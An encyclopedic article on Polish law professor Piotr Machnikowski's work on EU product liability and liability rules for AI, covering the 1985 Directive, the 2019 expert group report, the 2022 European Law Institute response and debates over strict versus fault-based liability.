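# Piotr Machnikowski on EU liability rules for AI and product liability

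## Machnikowski's career and his study of the 1985 product liability rules

Product liability law sets out when the maker of a product must pay for harm the product causes. The central EU text on the subject since 1985 has been Council Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive). Lawyers and EU institutions have argued for about a decade over whether its rules can work for software and artificial intelligence. Piotr Machnikowski, professor of civil law at the University of Wrocław in Poland, has taken part in that debate as a scholar and as an adviser to the European Commission.

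He joined the Wrocław faculty in 1998 and has headed its Department of Civil Law and Private International Law since 2007, according to the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that proposes reforms of European law. He has been a member of the Institute since 2011 and has sat on its Council since 2021. He has also worked at the law firm Dentons since 2016, advising on complex litigation, according to the Legal 500's directory profile *Piotr Machnikowski*. He sits as an arbitrator in commercial disputes. From 2013 to 2015 he was a member of Poland's Civil Law Codification Commission, which drafts changes to the country's private law, and he returned when the prime minister appointed a new commission in May 2024. At the nomination ceremony, the justice minister named problems arising from artificial intelligence among the matters the commission should address, according to the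 University of Wrocław's *Our scientist rejoins the Codification Commission of Civil Law* (2024).

Machnikowski has done much of his work on liability with others. He belongs to the European Group on Tort Law, the group of academics that wrote the Principles of European Tort Law, a set of non-binding model rules. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies (2019) lists him among the fifteen members of the formation that wrote the Commission's 2019 report on liability for AI. It therefore matters whether a given claim comes from a text he wrote alone, one he co-wrote or one issued by a body he belonged to.

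### Strict liability and fault liability

Tort law determines when one person must repair harm suffered by another. It began with the principle that people pay for harm they cause through their own fault. As technology developed, European lawmakers added duties to pay even when the person was not at fault, according to a description of a later project led by Machnikowski from Narodowe Centrum Nauki, Poland's National Science Centre.

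To illustrate the difference, suppose a robot lawnmower rolls through a gap in a hedge and cuts a neighbour's foot, and the neighbour sues the owner.

Under fault liability, the owner pays only if she broke a required standard of conduct, and the neighbour has to prove that she did. He might show that she knew about the gap and left the mower running unattended. If nobody can establish what she knew or did, he receives no compensation.

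Reversing the burden of proof does not change the standard of conduct, but the owner must now show that she met it, for example with evidence that she had checked the boundary that morning. She is liable if the evidence is inconclusive.

Under strict liability, she owes compensation even if she proves that she did everything a sensible person would do. The neighbour must still show that he suffered harm and that the mower caused it.

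All of these approaches existed in Europe before 1985. In his *Conclusions* to a 2016 book on product liability, Machnikowski wrote that fault, "at least theoretically", played the key role in claims against producers in most of the countries he compared. Courts often softened this requirement by treating the marketing of a dangerous product as a wrong in itself, or by presuming fault or inferring it from the damage. Spain, Norway and probably Switzerland already had liability independent of fault. In Austria and Germany, limits on a company's liability for its employees weakened the position of people injured by factory-made goods.

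### How the 1985 Directive works

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) added one common claim to this variety by making the producer liable for damage caused by a defect in its product. The neighbour with the injured foot could therefore claim against the company that made the mower. He also kept any claim national law already gave him against the owner or the producer.

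Under the 1985 rules, "producer" includes the maker of the finished product, the maker of a component or raw material, and any company that puts its own name or trade mark on the goods. A business that imports the product into the Community is also liable as a producer. If the victim cannot identify the producer, each supplier is treated as the producer unless it names the producer or its own supplier within a reasonable time. If several of these parties are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

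The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it does not provide "the safety which a person is entitled to expect". A court judges this in light of all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, what use the producer could reasonably expect, and when it put the product on the market. A product is not defective merely because a better one came out later.

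Compensation covers death and personal injury, as well as damage above 500 ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro) to other property. That property must be of a type ordinarily meant for private use, and the victim must have mainly used it that way. If the mower also wrecks the neighbour's greenhouse, he may claim for the greenhouse, but the rules don't cover the mower itself and wouldn't cover a commercial nursery's greenhouse. Payment for pain and suffering depends on national law. The victim has three years to sue from the day he knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. Even if those three years have not run out, his rights end ten years after the producer put that individual item on the market, unless he has already sued.

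The producer can then avoid liability by proving one of several defences. It can show, for instance, that the defect probably arose after the product left its hands, or that the defect results from compliance with mandatory regulations. The development risk defence is the most disputed. Suppose the plastic guard over the mower's blades turns brittle after years of sunlight, through a chemical process that no scientist had discovered when the producer sold the machine. Even if the neighbour proves that the guard is unsafe, the producer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale did not allow the defect to be discovered. It is not enough for the producer to prove that it did not know about the defect itself. Member states may remove this defence in their national law.

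Lawyers call this liability strict, even though the victim has to prove a defect, because the test concerns the product. The preamble to the 1985 Directive calls it "liability without fault". If one mower in a million leaves the factory with a cracked guard, the producer pays for any resulting injury, however good its quality control was.

The label "strict" fits less well when the complaint is about the design of every unit, because asking whether a design should have been safer is close to asking whether the designer was careful enough. Santos Silva, Fairgrieve, Machnikowski and eight co-authors discuss this difficulty in *Relevance of Risk-benefit for Assessing Defectiveness of a Product* (2021). They wrote in a personal capacity, although nearly all of them sat on the Commission's expert group. They observe that the liability is "commonly described as" strict but depends on a defect,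 and they call the development risk defence "a sort of negligence consideration" with a much higher standard of diligence.

The same article discusses how a court should measure safety. The co-authors argue that if the test were what consumers actually expect, producers' duties would depend on popular ideas that may be quite unrealistic. They give the example of autonomous vehicles, where people treat each accident as evidence that the technology is unsafe, even though accidents are few for the distance driven. They admit that they know of no research on this gap between expectation and actual safety, so the example rests on their impression. Their legal point does not depend on it, because the word "entitled" already suggests a standard set by the court. They think a court could set that standard partly by weighing a product's overall benefits against its overall risks. They are more doubtful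 about the American method of comparing the cost of a safer design with the safety it would add.

### The 2016 book and the project behind it

Machnikowski's main study of these rules is *European Product Liability*, which he edited and for which he wrote the introduction and conclusions. Intersentia published it on 2 August 2016, though some catalogues give 2017 because the chapters went online in December of that year. The book presents the results of an international project that he led and Poland's National Science Centre funded. The researchers examined whether the 1985 Directive was still an adequate response to unsafe products after thirty years, given the technologies then arriving on the market.

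In his *Introduction*, Machnikowski explained why he was asking early. Lawmakers of the 20th century could wait until a new technology had settled into society before responding, because revolutions on the scale of steam or electricity occurred about once a century. He doubted that their successors would have "such comfort". Luke Nottage, who reviewed the book in the University of Sydney's *Comparing Consumer Product Safety Law for New Markets and Technologies*, reports that the technologies Machnikowski had in mind range from cloud services and connected appliances to regenerative medicine and 3D printing. Artificial intelligence is not listed by name, and the nearest entries are the automation of knowledge work, advanced robotics and autonomous vehicles.

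Sixteen national reports follow a commentary on the 1985 Directive that Machnikowski wrote with seven others: twelve on European countries and one each on Canada, Israel, South Africa and the United States. The reports show that near-identical rules produce very different amounts of litigation. By Nottage's rough reading, lawsuits are very common in Austria, France and Germany and rare in Poland, Spain and the Czech Republic. The causes mostly lie outside product liability law. German victims made little use of the new rules until a 2002 reform let them claim for pain and suffering. In Italy, the older negligence provisions, which reverse the burden of proof, remained the familiar route. The Polish report describes high costs, slow procedure and an unclear standard of proof.

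Michael Faure, a professor of comparative law and economics, contributed the chapter *Economic Analysis of Product Liability*. He asks the standard economic question of whether liability gives companies enough reason to prevent accidents, both under the 1985 Directive and for new technologies. He also draws on the economics of federalism to question whether product liability needs European rules at all. Nottage found the chapter "rather general".

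### Whether the old rules could cope

The findings appear in the University of Wrocław's *Podsumowanie międzynarodowego projektu badawczego*, a Polish summary of the project. It is unsigned but names Machnikowski as project leader. Its opening lines match those of his signed conclusions almost word for word, and it covers the same headings. The views in it are very probably his own, although formally they belong to the project.

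The team generally complained that the 1985 Directive had frozen the law. Member states may not adopt stricter or milder rules within its field, apart from a few options, and amendments are rare. Europe had therefore kept ideas about danger and compensation from the 1970s, while other countries had updated theirs. South Africa's newer statute covers software, data and even professional advice. American courts had moved towards asking whether a safer alternative design was possible and at what cost, which brought their strict liability closer to negligence.

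The team thought new technology raised few entirely new problems. Products now depend on the cooperation of many independent firms, and users cannot understand how the products work, but both problems existed before in milder form. Only the dependence on digital data seemed to the team to be a new kind of problem, and even that had a precedent in the old dispute over whether a printed book can be defective because its contents are wrong.

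Data was also the worst fit for the 1985 Directive. The Directive defined a "product" as a movable item or electricity, and the team accepted the prevailing view that this excluded intangible goods. It found the consequences hard to defend, because a program sold on a disc would be a product while the same program sent over the internet would not. The reasons for strict liability, such as compensating victims or spreading the cost of accidents, apply just as strongly to products with no physical form. The University of Wrocław summary therefore recommends that either the EU legislature or the Court of Justice recognise data as a product. Until then, victims of faulty software would have to rely on general national tort law, which would usually offer some remedy, but a different one in each country.

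If faulty navigation code causes the robot mower to injure someone, the code plays the same role as a faulty gear, and the team wanted its author to be liable as the producer of a component. The same would apply to data that the mower fetches from the cloud. If a later update introduces the fault, the team thought the firm that issued the update should be liable as a component producer. It thought it unreasonable to hold the producer of the whole machine liable, because that producer no longer had any influence over the defect.

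The team treated missing updates differently. A mower may be secure on the day of sale and become dangerous two years later because criminals have learned to take control of it. The team argued that people are entitled to expect protection against new digital threats for as long as they use a product, so the mower is defective, and both its producer and the software's producer should be liable. A warning would not help, because the user cannot repair the code. This argument is persuasive as policy but strained as a reading of the 1985 text. The producer has a defence when the defect arose after it put the product on the market, and the team itself noted that the rules tie the assessment of a defect to that moment.

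The national reports often mentioned that proving a defect and its causal link to the harm was difficult and expensive, and advancing technology was likely to make it more so. Courts could ease the victim's task, but they did so unevenly, and the required certainty ranged from "more likely than not" to full conviction. The team suggested considering a presumption of both defect and causation whenever harm follows the use of a product, because the producer usually knows more about how the product works and can better afford to find the real cause. This would be a large change, because the neighbour would need to show little more than that he was hurt while the mower was running, and the producer would then have to disprove the defect or the causal link.

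The project team was more cautious about the development risk defence. Among the countries studied, only France and Spain had excluded it, and only for certain products, with no visible effect on producers or insurers. The team also found no unacceptable results in the national reports where the defence was available. It was content to let each member state choose, since a state could remove the defence quickly if firms began to rush untested technologies to market. Medicines were a possible exception, because patients do not choose them freely and the harm may appear many years later. Because harm can appear so late, the team also wanted to rethink the ten-year limit, perhaps by lifting it for personal injury and capping some of the compensation in return.

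These conclusions rest more on legal reasoning than on experience, because there were few judgments to check them against. Nottage observed that the national reporters did not examine new technologies in much detail where case law was sparse.

The team also wanted to narrow liability in one respect. People who make something mainly for their own use and sell the surplus, such as households that supply electricity locally, could count as producers under the 1985 Directive. The team thought they should not, because they cannot spread the cost of an accident over many customers and do not earn the kind of profit that would make it fair for them to carry the risk.

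## The 2019 expert report: when producers and operators should be liable for AI

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on civil liability for robots and AI. The Commission set up its Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in March 2018 and divided it into two formations. One advised on the 1985 Directive and consisted largely of interested parties. The other, the New Technologies Formation, consisted mainly of academics. Its wider task was to judge whether liability law in general, both national and European, suited technologies such as AI and advanced robotics, and to recommend changes if it did not. This task did not include contract law or product safety rules.

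The New Technologies Formation of the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. With help from technical experts, it worked through cases such as self-driving cars, drones, smart homes and automated decisions in finance. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), sets out 34 numbered findings.

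The 2019 report lists Machnikowski as a member of this formation, but a footnote to his 2021 article with Santos Silva and colleagues places him in the product liability formation, so he may have sat in both. The 2019 report credits no passage to a particular member, so its findings can be attributed only to the formation as a whole. The findings do not bind the Commission and, according to a notice at the front of the report, reflect only the authors' views.

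The experts found that national law already gave victims of new technology at least basic protection. They worried that some victims could receive less compensation because a machine had done what a person or a conventional device used to do, or could find it too expensive to prove a claim. They also thought that the loss sometimes fell on someone who neither controlled the risk nor benefited from it.

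Suppose a retailer's small delivery robot runs into a pedestrian and breaks her leg. The experts considered almost the same case and listed possible causes. The robot may have been defective from the start, the retailer may have missed an update, or an employee may have overloaded it. A hacker may have taken control, teenagers may have jumped on it for fun, or a roof tile may have fallen from a nearby building.

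### Strict liability of the operator

The pedestrian's simplest claim would be against the operator, whom the experts defined as the person who controls the risk of running a technology and benefits from running it. They preferred this term to "owner", "user" or "keeper" because the owner of a highly automated machine may have little control over what it does.

The experts recommended strict liability for operators where technologies are, for example, "operated in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm". Whether harm is significant depends on how often it may occur and how severe it may be. The experts argued that people exposed to similar dangers should have similar claims, and many European countries already impose strict liability for cars and aircraft. They did not think novelty alone justified strict liability.

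The experts mainly had in mind machines that move in public spaces and have a certain weight and speed, such as delivery robots. Smart home appliances would typically not qualify for strict liability. Perhaps stationary surgical or industrial robots, which endanger a small number of people who usually have contractual rights or workers' compensation, would not qualify either. A robot lawnmower would probably not qualify while it stays in a private garden, but that might change once it leaves, because the experts would apply strict liability to a factory robot that strays into the street and hits a passer-by.

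If this rule applied to the delivery robot, the pedestrian would only have to prove her injury and that the robot caused it. But the experts gave no figures for weight or speed, so it is unclear how light or slow a robot would have to be to fall outside the rule.

More than one company may fit the definition of an operator. The retailer decides when and where the robot makes deliveries, so it is the "frontend operator". If a technology company continuously updates the software, supplies the maps and decides when the robot needs maintenance, it is the "backend operator". The experts would place strict liability on whichever operator has more control over the risk. They did not want the choice to depend on who benefits more, because benefits are often very hard to measure. They expected the frontend operator to have more control in many cases, but less often as machines come to depend on central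 services.

The experts thought legislators should ideally name the liable operator in advance to avoid uncertainty. For highly automated cars, legislators could choose the company that runs the system and enters the car in the national register. That company would take out insurance and recover the premiums through its fees.

The experts were cautious about making insurance compulsory for every new technology. Compulsory insurance is more suitable when the potential harm is more frequent or severe and the operator is less able to pay. But insurers may refuse to cover a risk they have no experience of, and legally requiring insurance could then keep the technology off the market. Where insurance is compulsory, the experts wanted a fund to compensate people injured by unidentified or uninsured machines. They also suggested states might treat people seriously injured through hacking the same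 way as victims of violent crime.

### Strict liability of the producer

If the robot was defective, the experts wanted the pedestrian to be able to claim against its producer as well as its operator. An operator that had compensated her could then try to recover some or all of the money from the producer.

The producer's liability would cover digital products and components as well as physical ones. The experts reasoned that software now does many of the jobs that physical objects did when the Council adopted the 1985 Directive. Like the 2016 project team, they thought the reasons for holding producers liable apply to both kinds of product.

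The producer would also remain liable after the product reached the market, as long as it or someone acting for it still controlled updates or digital services. It would be liable for a defect caused by a later update or service provided with its assent. It would also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe, but only while it had a duty to supply updates. The robot's producer would therefore be liable if new navigation software made the robot misjudge people stepping off a kerb. If the producer had issued an effective fix that the retailer never installed, the pedestrian would have a better case against the retailer.

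These findings are close to those of the 2016 project that Machnikowski led, but they differ on updates. If another firm issued a faulty update, the project team would not have held the producer of the whole machine liable, while the experts would if the producer had agreed to the update. The experts also offered victims less protection over missing updates than the project team, which wanted protection to last as long as the product was in use.

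The experts also proposed a narrower change to the rules of proof than the project team, which had suggested presuming both defect and causation. Under the 2019 findings, the victim must first prove that the technology caused the harm. The burden of proving a defect would be reversed only if it was disproportionately difficult or expensive to prove what level of safety the product should have met, or that it failed to meet it.

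The experts went further on the development risk defence than the project team, which would have let each member state choose. In Finding 14, they reject the defence for emerging digital technologies without qualification. Their explanation later in the report is narrower, and says that producers should lose the defence where they could predict that unforeseen developments might occur. The producer of a robot that learns from its surroundings knows that the robot may behave in ways nobody planned, so it could not rely on its failure to foresee a manoeuvre that injured a pedestrian. The experts did not resolve the discrepancy between the two passages. If the robot's casing broke through a chemical process that science had not yet discovered, the producer would be liable under Finding 14 but might have a defence under the later explanation.

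Machnikowski returned to this part of the scheme in a 2020 article he wrote alone, "Producers' Liability in the EC Expert Group Report on Liability for AI", in the Journal of European Tort Law. The report itself cites his 2016 conclusions on the difficulties with the 1985 Directive.

### Fault, and machines that replace human helpers

The experts kept fault liability alongside both forms of strict liability. Operators would have a duty to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it. Producers would have to design and describe their products so that operators could do this, and monitor those products after sale. If the retailer carelessly missed an update, the pedestrian could also claim for fault. This might help her if the strict liability rules capped compensation, as they often do.

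A retailer may have to pay when a courier it employs carelessly knocks somebody over. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The experts thought the retailer should not be able to avoid this liability by replacing the courier with a robot. They gave the example of a hospital whose surgical robot malfunctions in a way nobody could have foreseen. They thought the hospital should be liable, just as it would be for comparable misconduct by a human surgeon.

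Vicarious liability rules vary between countries, and the experts would extend these differences to machines. German law lets an employer avoid liability by showing that it selected and supervised the worker carefully, while Polish law makes an employer strictly liable for a subordinate's culpable conduct. The pedestrian's claim on this ground might therefore succeed in Poland but fail in Germany.

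It is also unclear how a court should decide whether a robot has "misbehaved", and the experts reached no final conclusion. They thought the most convincing answer was to compare the machine with a human until machines become better at preventing harm, and after that with comparable machines on the market. If a surgical robot makes a cut twice as long as a surgeon would have made, the failure is easy to establish. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robot's, the court would have to ask whether the hospital should have bought a better robot.

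### Proving what happened

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies would still generally require victims to prove what caused their harm. But it listed factors that might justify making this easier, including how likely it is that the technology contributed and how far anyone can reconstruct what happened inside it.

In the delivery robot example, suppose a court finds a 70% likelihood that an original defect, a missed update or overloading caused the accident, and attributes all three to the retailer's side. No single cause reaches 50%, so the pedestrian cannot prove any particular failure. Under the experts' approach, the retailer would have to prove that none of the three caused the accident. This matters most where her claim depends on a specific failure, because under strict liability she only has to connect her injury to the robot.

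Records from the robot could settle many of these questions. The experts wanted producers to build in logging when the information is typically essential for establishing what happened and recording it is proportionate. They thought logging was appropriate for self-driving cars but not for a talking doll, which would have to record children's conversations. If the log were missing or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the court would presume that the log would have proved her point, unless the defendant showed otherwise. A retailer that had to pay only because the robot kept no log could recover the money from the producer.

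The experts also proposed that if a defendant broke a safety rule, including one on cybersecurity, and the harm was of the kind the rule was meant to prevent, the burden of proving causation, fault or a defect could shift to the defendant. They considered a presumption in favour of companies that comply with the rules, but rejected it partly because technology changes quickly and companies need to respond to new threats sooner than legislators can.

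Suppose instead that separate companies provide the robot's body, navigation software and maps, and market the system together. The pedestrian can show that one of these elements caused the accident in a way that triggers liability, but not which one. The experts would treat the three firms as a "commercial and technological unit" and let her claim the full amount from any of them. They feared that firms might otherwise split their products into separate components to obscure who was responsible. A mobile network provider would normally fall outside the unit, because the robot could use another network.

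This departs from the model rules in the Principles of European Tort Law, under which each possible wrongdoer pays in proportion to the likelihood that it caused the damage. If the pedestrian's loss is €90,000 and the three firms are equally likely to have caused it, each owes €30,000. She loses a third of her compensation if one of them is insolvent. Under the 2019 findings, she could recover the full amount from a solvent firm, which would then have to seek contributions from the others.

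### Objections to the scheme

Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), private law scholars in Pisa, accept much of the experts' diagnosis in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* but criticise many of the remedies. They argue that "AI and other emerging digital technologies" is too broad a category to regulate, because it covers everything from vacuum cleaners to trading software. They favour separate rules for each class of application, as legislators have written for drones and self-driving cars.

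The experts themselves rejected a single solution for all technologies. Bertolini and Episcopo reply that the scheme really distinguishes only between higher and lower risk, and that this distinction is circular unless somebody defines "significant harm". An operator would not know which standard applied until a court decided after an accident. There is also little data for estimating the risks of new products. This criticism would be strong if a legislature copied the findings into a statute, but it is weaker if the findings are treated as guidance, because legislators could list the machines covered. The experts did ask legislators to specify which operator is liable.

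The critics also question the emphasis on movement and public places. A smart appliance could burn down a private house and kill the guests, and software that never moves could cause heavy losses on financial markets. The experts reply that strict liability typically covers only physical harm to people or property, not financial losses. Their answer on private places is less complete because it relies partly on contractual protection, which only some countries extend to guests. Injured guests could still claim against the appliance's producer, but only if the appliance was defective.

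Bertolini and Episcopo doubt that access to logs would help most victims. A company could avoid the presumption by handing over its data, leaving the victim to pay an engineer to interpret it, and people with small claims would give up. The experts anticipated part of this problem. They wanted companies to disclose logs in a readable format and courts to consider who is able to interpret the data. But courts in different countries could easily disagree about terms such as "disproportionate difficulties". Bertolini and Episcopo suggest that it may be better to release victims from proving defect and causation and let the producer or operator rebut both. This is close to what Machnikowski's project team suggested in 2016, and it would be simpler for the pedestrian than the balancing exercise in the 2019 findings.

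They also object that the scheme multiplies defendants. After a crash involving a self-driving car, the victim might have to consider the producer, the backend operator, the owner and the driver, and she might sue whoever has the least money. They would prefer one clearly identified party who pays first and can insure against the cost. The experts wanted victims to have overlapping claims and defendants to settle any dispute over shares later. This can help a victim when several parties each owe her the full amount. It helps less with operators, because strict liability falls on the one with more control, and the pedestrian may not know how the retailer and the technology company divide their work.

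Bertolini and Episcopo also defend legal personality for some machines, again so that the victim has a single defendant. The European Parliament had asked the Commission to consider this idea in 2017. They compare it to the legal personality of a company. The law could require a class of robots to be registered, hold minimum capital and perhaps carry insurance. The pedestrian would then sue the robot, and the firms behind it would own shares in it and bear its losses in proportion.

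The experts concluded that liability law does not need to give robots legal personality. A robot can pay compensation only if somebody gives it money or insurance. If the funds are too small, they cap liability, and victims will try to claim against the people behind the machine. If the funds are large enough to match what victims would receive anyway, legal personality is a formality. It could still have the administrative convenience that the critics have in mind, but a law that names one operator and requires it to insure would achieve much the same result without creating a new legal person.

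## Strict or fault liability for harm caused by AI

A rule that presumes fault is a compromise between strict and fault liability. The victim does not have to prove that the business was careless, but the business does not have to pay if it shows that it was careful. In 2022, Machnikowski and six co-authors recommended a very similar rule for much of the harm caused by AI. In a 2024 article that he wrote alone, he argued that presuming fault gives too little protection to people harmed by defective products.

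### Why presumed fault is not enough for products

In 2024, Machnikowski asked whether the Principles of European Tort Law could help victims whom the 1985 Directive leaves out. The drafters of the Principles deliberately included no rule on defective products, because the 1985 Directive already covered the subject in detail. But technology has since opened gaps in that coverage. If a bug in a downloaded game makes a computer's graphics card overheat, the owner has no claim under the 1985 Directive because the game does not count as a product. Machnikowski accepted that his question was theoretical, since the Principles bind no court, but he thought a model for legislation should be able to deal with such cases.

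Article 5:101 of the Principles imposes strict liability only for abnormally dangerous activities, which are those that are not in common use and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of damage even when people take all due care. Machnikowski concluded that the article does not apply to producers, because careful design, production and quality control could prevent most product defects.

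Article 4:202 looks more promising. It makes a business liable for harm caused by a defect in its operations or its output, unless the business proves that it met the required standard of conduct. The rule applies only to businesses that use staff or technical equipment, but almost every producer does. In some respects it is more generous to victims than the 1985 Directive. It treats products and services alike, so it covers software however the customer receives it. It can apply to a defect that appears after the sale, if a careful business would have recalled the product or warned buyers. It also covers more kinds of harm, possibly including the misuse of personal data.

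However, the victim still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, and even then a business that took due care can escape liability. Machnikowski identified two situations in which the victim therefore bears the loss. In the first, the cause of the defect is known and due care would not have prevented it. In the second, nobody can establish the cause, but the business proves that it took all the care required. He thought producers would find this difficult but not impossible to prove, especially in industries with recognised and certified procedures. Under the 1985 Directive, the producer would normally bear the loss in both situations.

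Machnikowski therefore thought that Article 4:202 went as far as fault liability can go, and that defective products need a strict rule. He did not think the Principles could easily include one, because a rule specifically for products would be too detailed for them and a general rule would require reworking Article 5:101. He looked instead to the Commission's proposal for a new product liability directive.

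Machnikowski's argument is most persuasive for defects with unknown causes. Unavoidable defects may have few victims, since he wrote that care would prevent most defects and gave no figures for how often careful producers sell defective goods. Unknown causes will probably matter more as products rely more on software, where faults are hard to detect.

One could object that the 1985 rules also excuse some blameless producers, through the development risk defence. In 2021 Machnikowski and his co-authors compared that defence to negligence. Writing alone in 2024, he stressed that the defence does not depend on the producer's conduct, so a producer cannot succeed merely by showing that it followed good practice.

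### The burglar alarm

In one of Machnikowski's examples, an error in a firmware update (an update to a device's built-in software) shuts off a homeowner's burglar alarm, and a burglar then robs the house.

The homeowner cannot recover from the alarm's producer under the 1985 Directive, because the alarm was not defective when it left the factory. She also cannot easily argue that the update was itself a defective product. The 2016 project team had hoped that the Court of Justice might recognise data as a product, but by 2024 Machnikowski thought the wording left little room for this. Theft may also fall outside the 1985 Directive, which compensates "damage to, or destruction of" property, though Machnikowski does not discuss this.

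Under Article 4:202, it would not matter that the defect appeared after the sale. The homeowner would have to prove that the alarm fell short of what people could reasonably expect from this particular company, and that a working alarm would have prevented her loss. The standard depends partly on the company's characteristics, such as the scale of its operations, so a court might expect less of a small firm than of a multinational.

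The result would then depend on how the error got into the update. If the company released the update without testing it, it would have to pay. If the error came from a flaw in a programming tool that no reasonable test would have revealed, the company would owe nothing. It would also owe nothing if nobody could explain the error and the company proved that it had followed all accepted testing procedures. A strict rule that covered updates would make the company liable in all three cases, subject to any development risk defence.

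Poland is preparing such a rule to implement the 2024 Directive. The Civil Law Codification Commission (Komisja Kodyfikacyjna Prawa Cywilnego), to which Machnikowski belongs, produced a draft. Rzeczpospolita's *Oprogramowanie stanie się w polskim prawie takim samym produktem* reported in September 2026 that the justice ministry's bill would let consumers claim for harm caused by unsafe software and updates. According to gov.pl's *Uzasadnienie*, the explanatory memorandum to the draft, a product meant to prevent harm can be defective just because it fails to do so. The producer also remains responsible for defects that arise while it still controls the product, including through updates. But the old rules would still apply to products that reached the market before the new law takes effect, so homeowners with older alarms would still face the problem Machnikowski described.

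### Harm from AI outside product liability

The more lenient approach appears in the European Law Institute's 2022 answer to a Commission consultation, *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation*. Machnikowski wrote it with Koch, Borghetti and four others, and the Institute's Council adopted it. The response proposed extending strict product liability to software, including AI. It then discussed harm that product liability would still not cover. Some losses, such as purely financial ones, do not qualify for compensation. Other harm may come from interactions between several systems, or the victim may want to claim against someone other than the producer.

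Koch and colleagues thought ordinary fault liability could leave some of these victims without compensation, because outsiders often cannot see how an AI system reached its result, let alone prove that a person made a mistake. But they would consider strict liability only for particular systems or situations that are inherently dangerous. Strict liability usually falls on the keeper of something dangerous, and AI is often not dangerous in itself. The danger depends on where and how extensively people use it.

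They also doubted that a "high-risk" label under the draft AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, would be enough to justify strict liability. They gave no example there, but software that screens job applicants illustrates the problem. The draft classed it as high-risk because it can affect people's rights and careers, but it does not endanger bystanders the way a car does.

For many other uses, Koch and colleagues suggested a rebuttable presumption that the defendant breached an objective duty of care. To escape liability, the defendant would have to prove that it did everything people could reasonably expect, given the state of knowledge at the time. It might have to justify how it designed the system, monitored it or protected it from bad data. They thought the presumption would encourage companies to build systems whose decisions they can explain. The standard would also become more demanding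 as technology improved, without new legislation.

They compared this to liability for animals. A dog has some independence and may behave in ways its trainer did not anticipate. If it bites somebody, the victim can rarely identify when the owner made a mistake, because the bite may result from years of handling. Many European countries therefore presume that the owner was careless but let the owner prove otherwise, which should be harder with a more dangerous animal. The comparison fits the difficulty of proof well, but it fits less well where an AI system's developer keeps changing it remotely, because a breeder has no such influence over a dog after selling it.

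Koch and colleagues do not make it entirely clear how widely the presumption would apply. They first describe it as a balanced solution for autonomous systems, but later say that courts or legislators should use it cautiously, for instance where proving the standard of care and its breach would be disproportionately difficult or expensive. Under the second version, some victims of AI would still bear the ordinary burden of proof. They also reject a single regime for all AI because its uses and risks vary so much.

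They were even more cautious about presuming causation. If the victim cannot find out what caused the harm, the defendant may not be able to either, so whoever bears the burden of proof will often lose. They preferred to start with milder measures, such as requiring companies to keep logs and disclose them. The 2016 project team had been more willing to presume causation.

Koch and colleagues also adopted the 2019 experts' proposal to extend each country's vicarious liability rules to machines that replace human helpers. Some harm would still fall outside all these rules. For example, a biased recruitment system may deprive an applicant of the chance of a job, and only some member states compensate a lost chance. They wanted legislators to deal with such cases separately and strongly advised against inventing hybrid types of damage that would not fit into national law.

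### Whether the two positions conflict

Suppose a security company uses AI to sort alarm signals, and the system classifies a real break-in as a false alarm. The burglar injures a house guest who has no contract with the company.

If the AI system is defective, both the 2022 response and the 2024 article support strict liability for its producer. If the system is as safe as a person is entitled to expect and this was one of its rare mistakes, there is no defect, and the guest would need a claim against the security company. Sorting alarm signals is not inherently dangerous, so the company would probably face only a presumption of breach, which it could rebut by showing that it chose a suitable system and supervised it properly. The guest might still succeed if national law would have made the company liable for the same mistake by a human dispatcher.

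The two texts therefore mostly answer different questions. In 2024 Machnikowski asked who should pay when a product is defective. The relevant part of the 2022 response deals with harm caused by AI that product liability does not cover. Both texts apply to producers, because Koch and colleagues wanted the presumption of breach to cover designers and producers as well as users. The same producer could be strictly liable for the guest's injury but escape liability for a purely financial loss by proving that it was careful.

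Strict liability also needs some limit, which is a reason to treat the security company differently from a producer. Producers are strictly liable only for defective products, and keepers only for dangerous things. Without either limit, a business could have to pay whenever an ordinary AI tool contributed to harm, even if the tool worked as well as anyone could expect. Neither text makes the comparison in these terms, but it explains how Machnikowski could support both positions.

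Machnikowski's 2024 objection still applies to the victims covered by the presumption. The injured guest bears the loss if the security company was careful, even though the company chose to use the system and profits from it. Machnikowski noted that control over a risk and benefit from it are among the usual reasons for making producers pay. Koch and colleagues thought strict liability that ignored differences in danger would be excessive. Their view is a judgement about how to balance the interests of businesses and victims, on which other lawyers could reasonably disagree.

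The structure of a Polish book that Machnikowski edited, *Prawo deliktowe wobec nowych technologii* ("Tort law in the face of new technologies", 2023), supports the view that these are separate questions. Its last chapter, on whether Polish law is adequate for digital technology, deals separately with the fault of the person who caused the harm, the liability of producers, and the liability of users regardless of fault. Several people wrote the book, so its positions are not necessarily his. The book also covers digital personhood and compulsory insurance, and contains a critique of proportional liability, which the Principles of European Tort Law apply when there are several possible wrongdoers.

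The 2024 article acknowledges funding from a research project that Machnikowski led. According to Narodowe Centrum Nauki, the project's subjects included how far liability without fault should extend and whether Polish tort law meets the demands of justice. The project was to examine theories of corrective justice, which focus on restoring the balance between the person who caused a loss and the person who suffered it.

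### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside its product liability proposal. The proposed directive was more modest than either strict liability or a general presumption of breach. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. It would also have created a rebuttable presumption of causality to help victims connect the defendant's fault to what the AI system did. But victims would generally still have had to prove the fault itself, which Koch and colleagues had wanted to make easier.

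The Parliament had asked for more in 2020, when it called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, according to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's page tracking the proposal. Lawmakers suspended work on the proposal until the EU had adopted the AI Act, and the Commission sent an updated text in July 2024. A study for the Parliament that September recommended turning the proposal into a regulation on liability for software in general. But support remained weak, and the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary.

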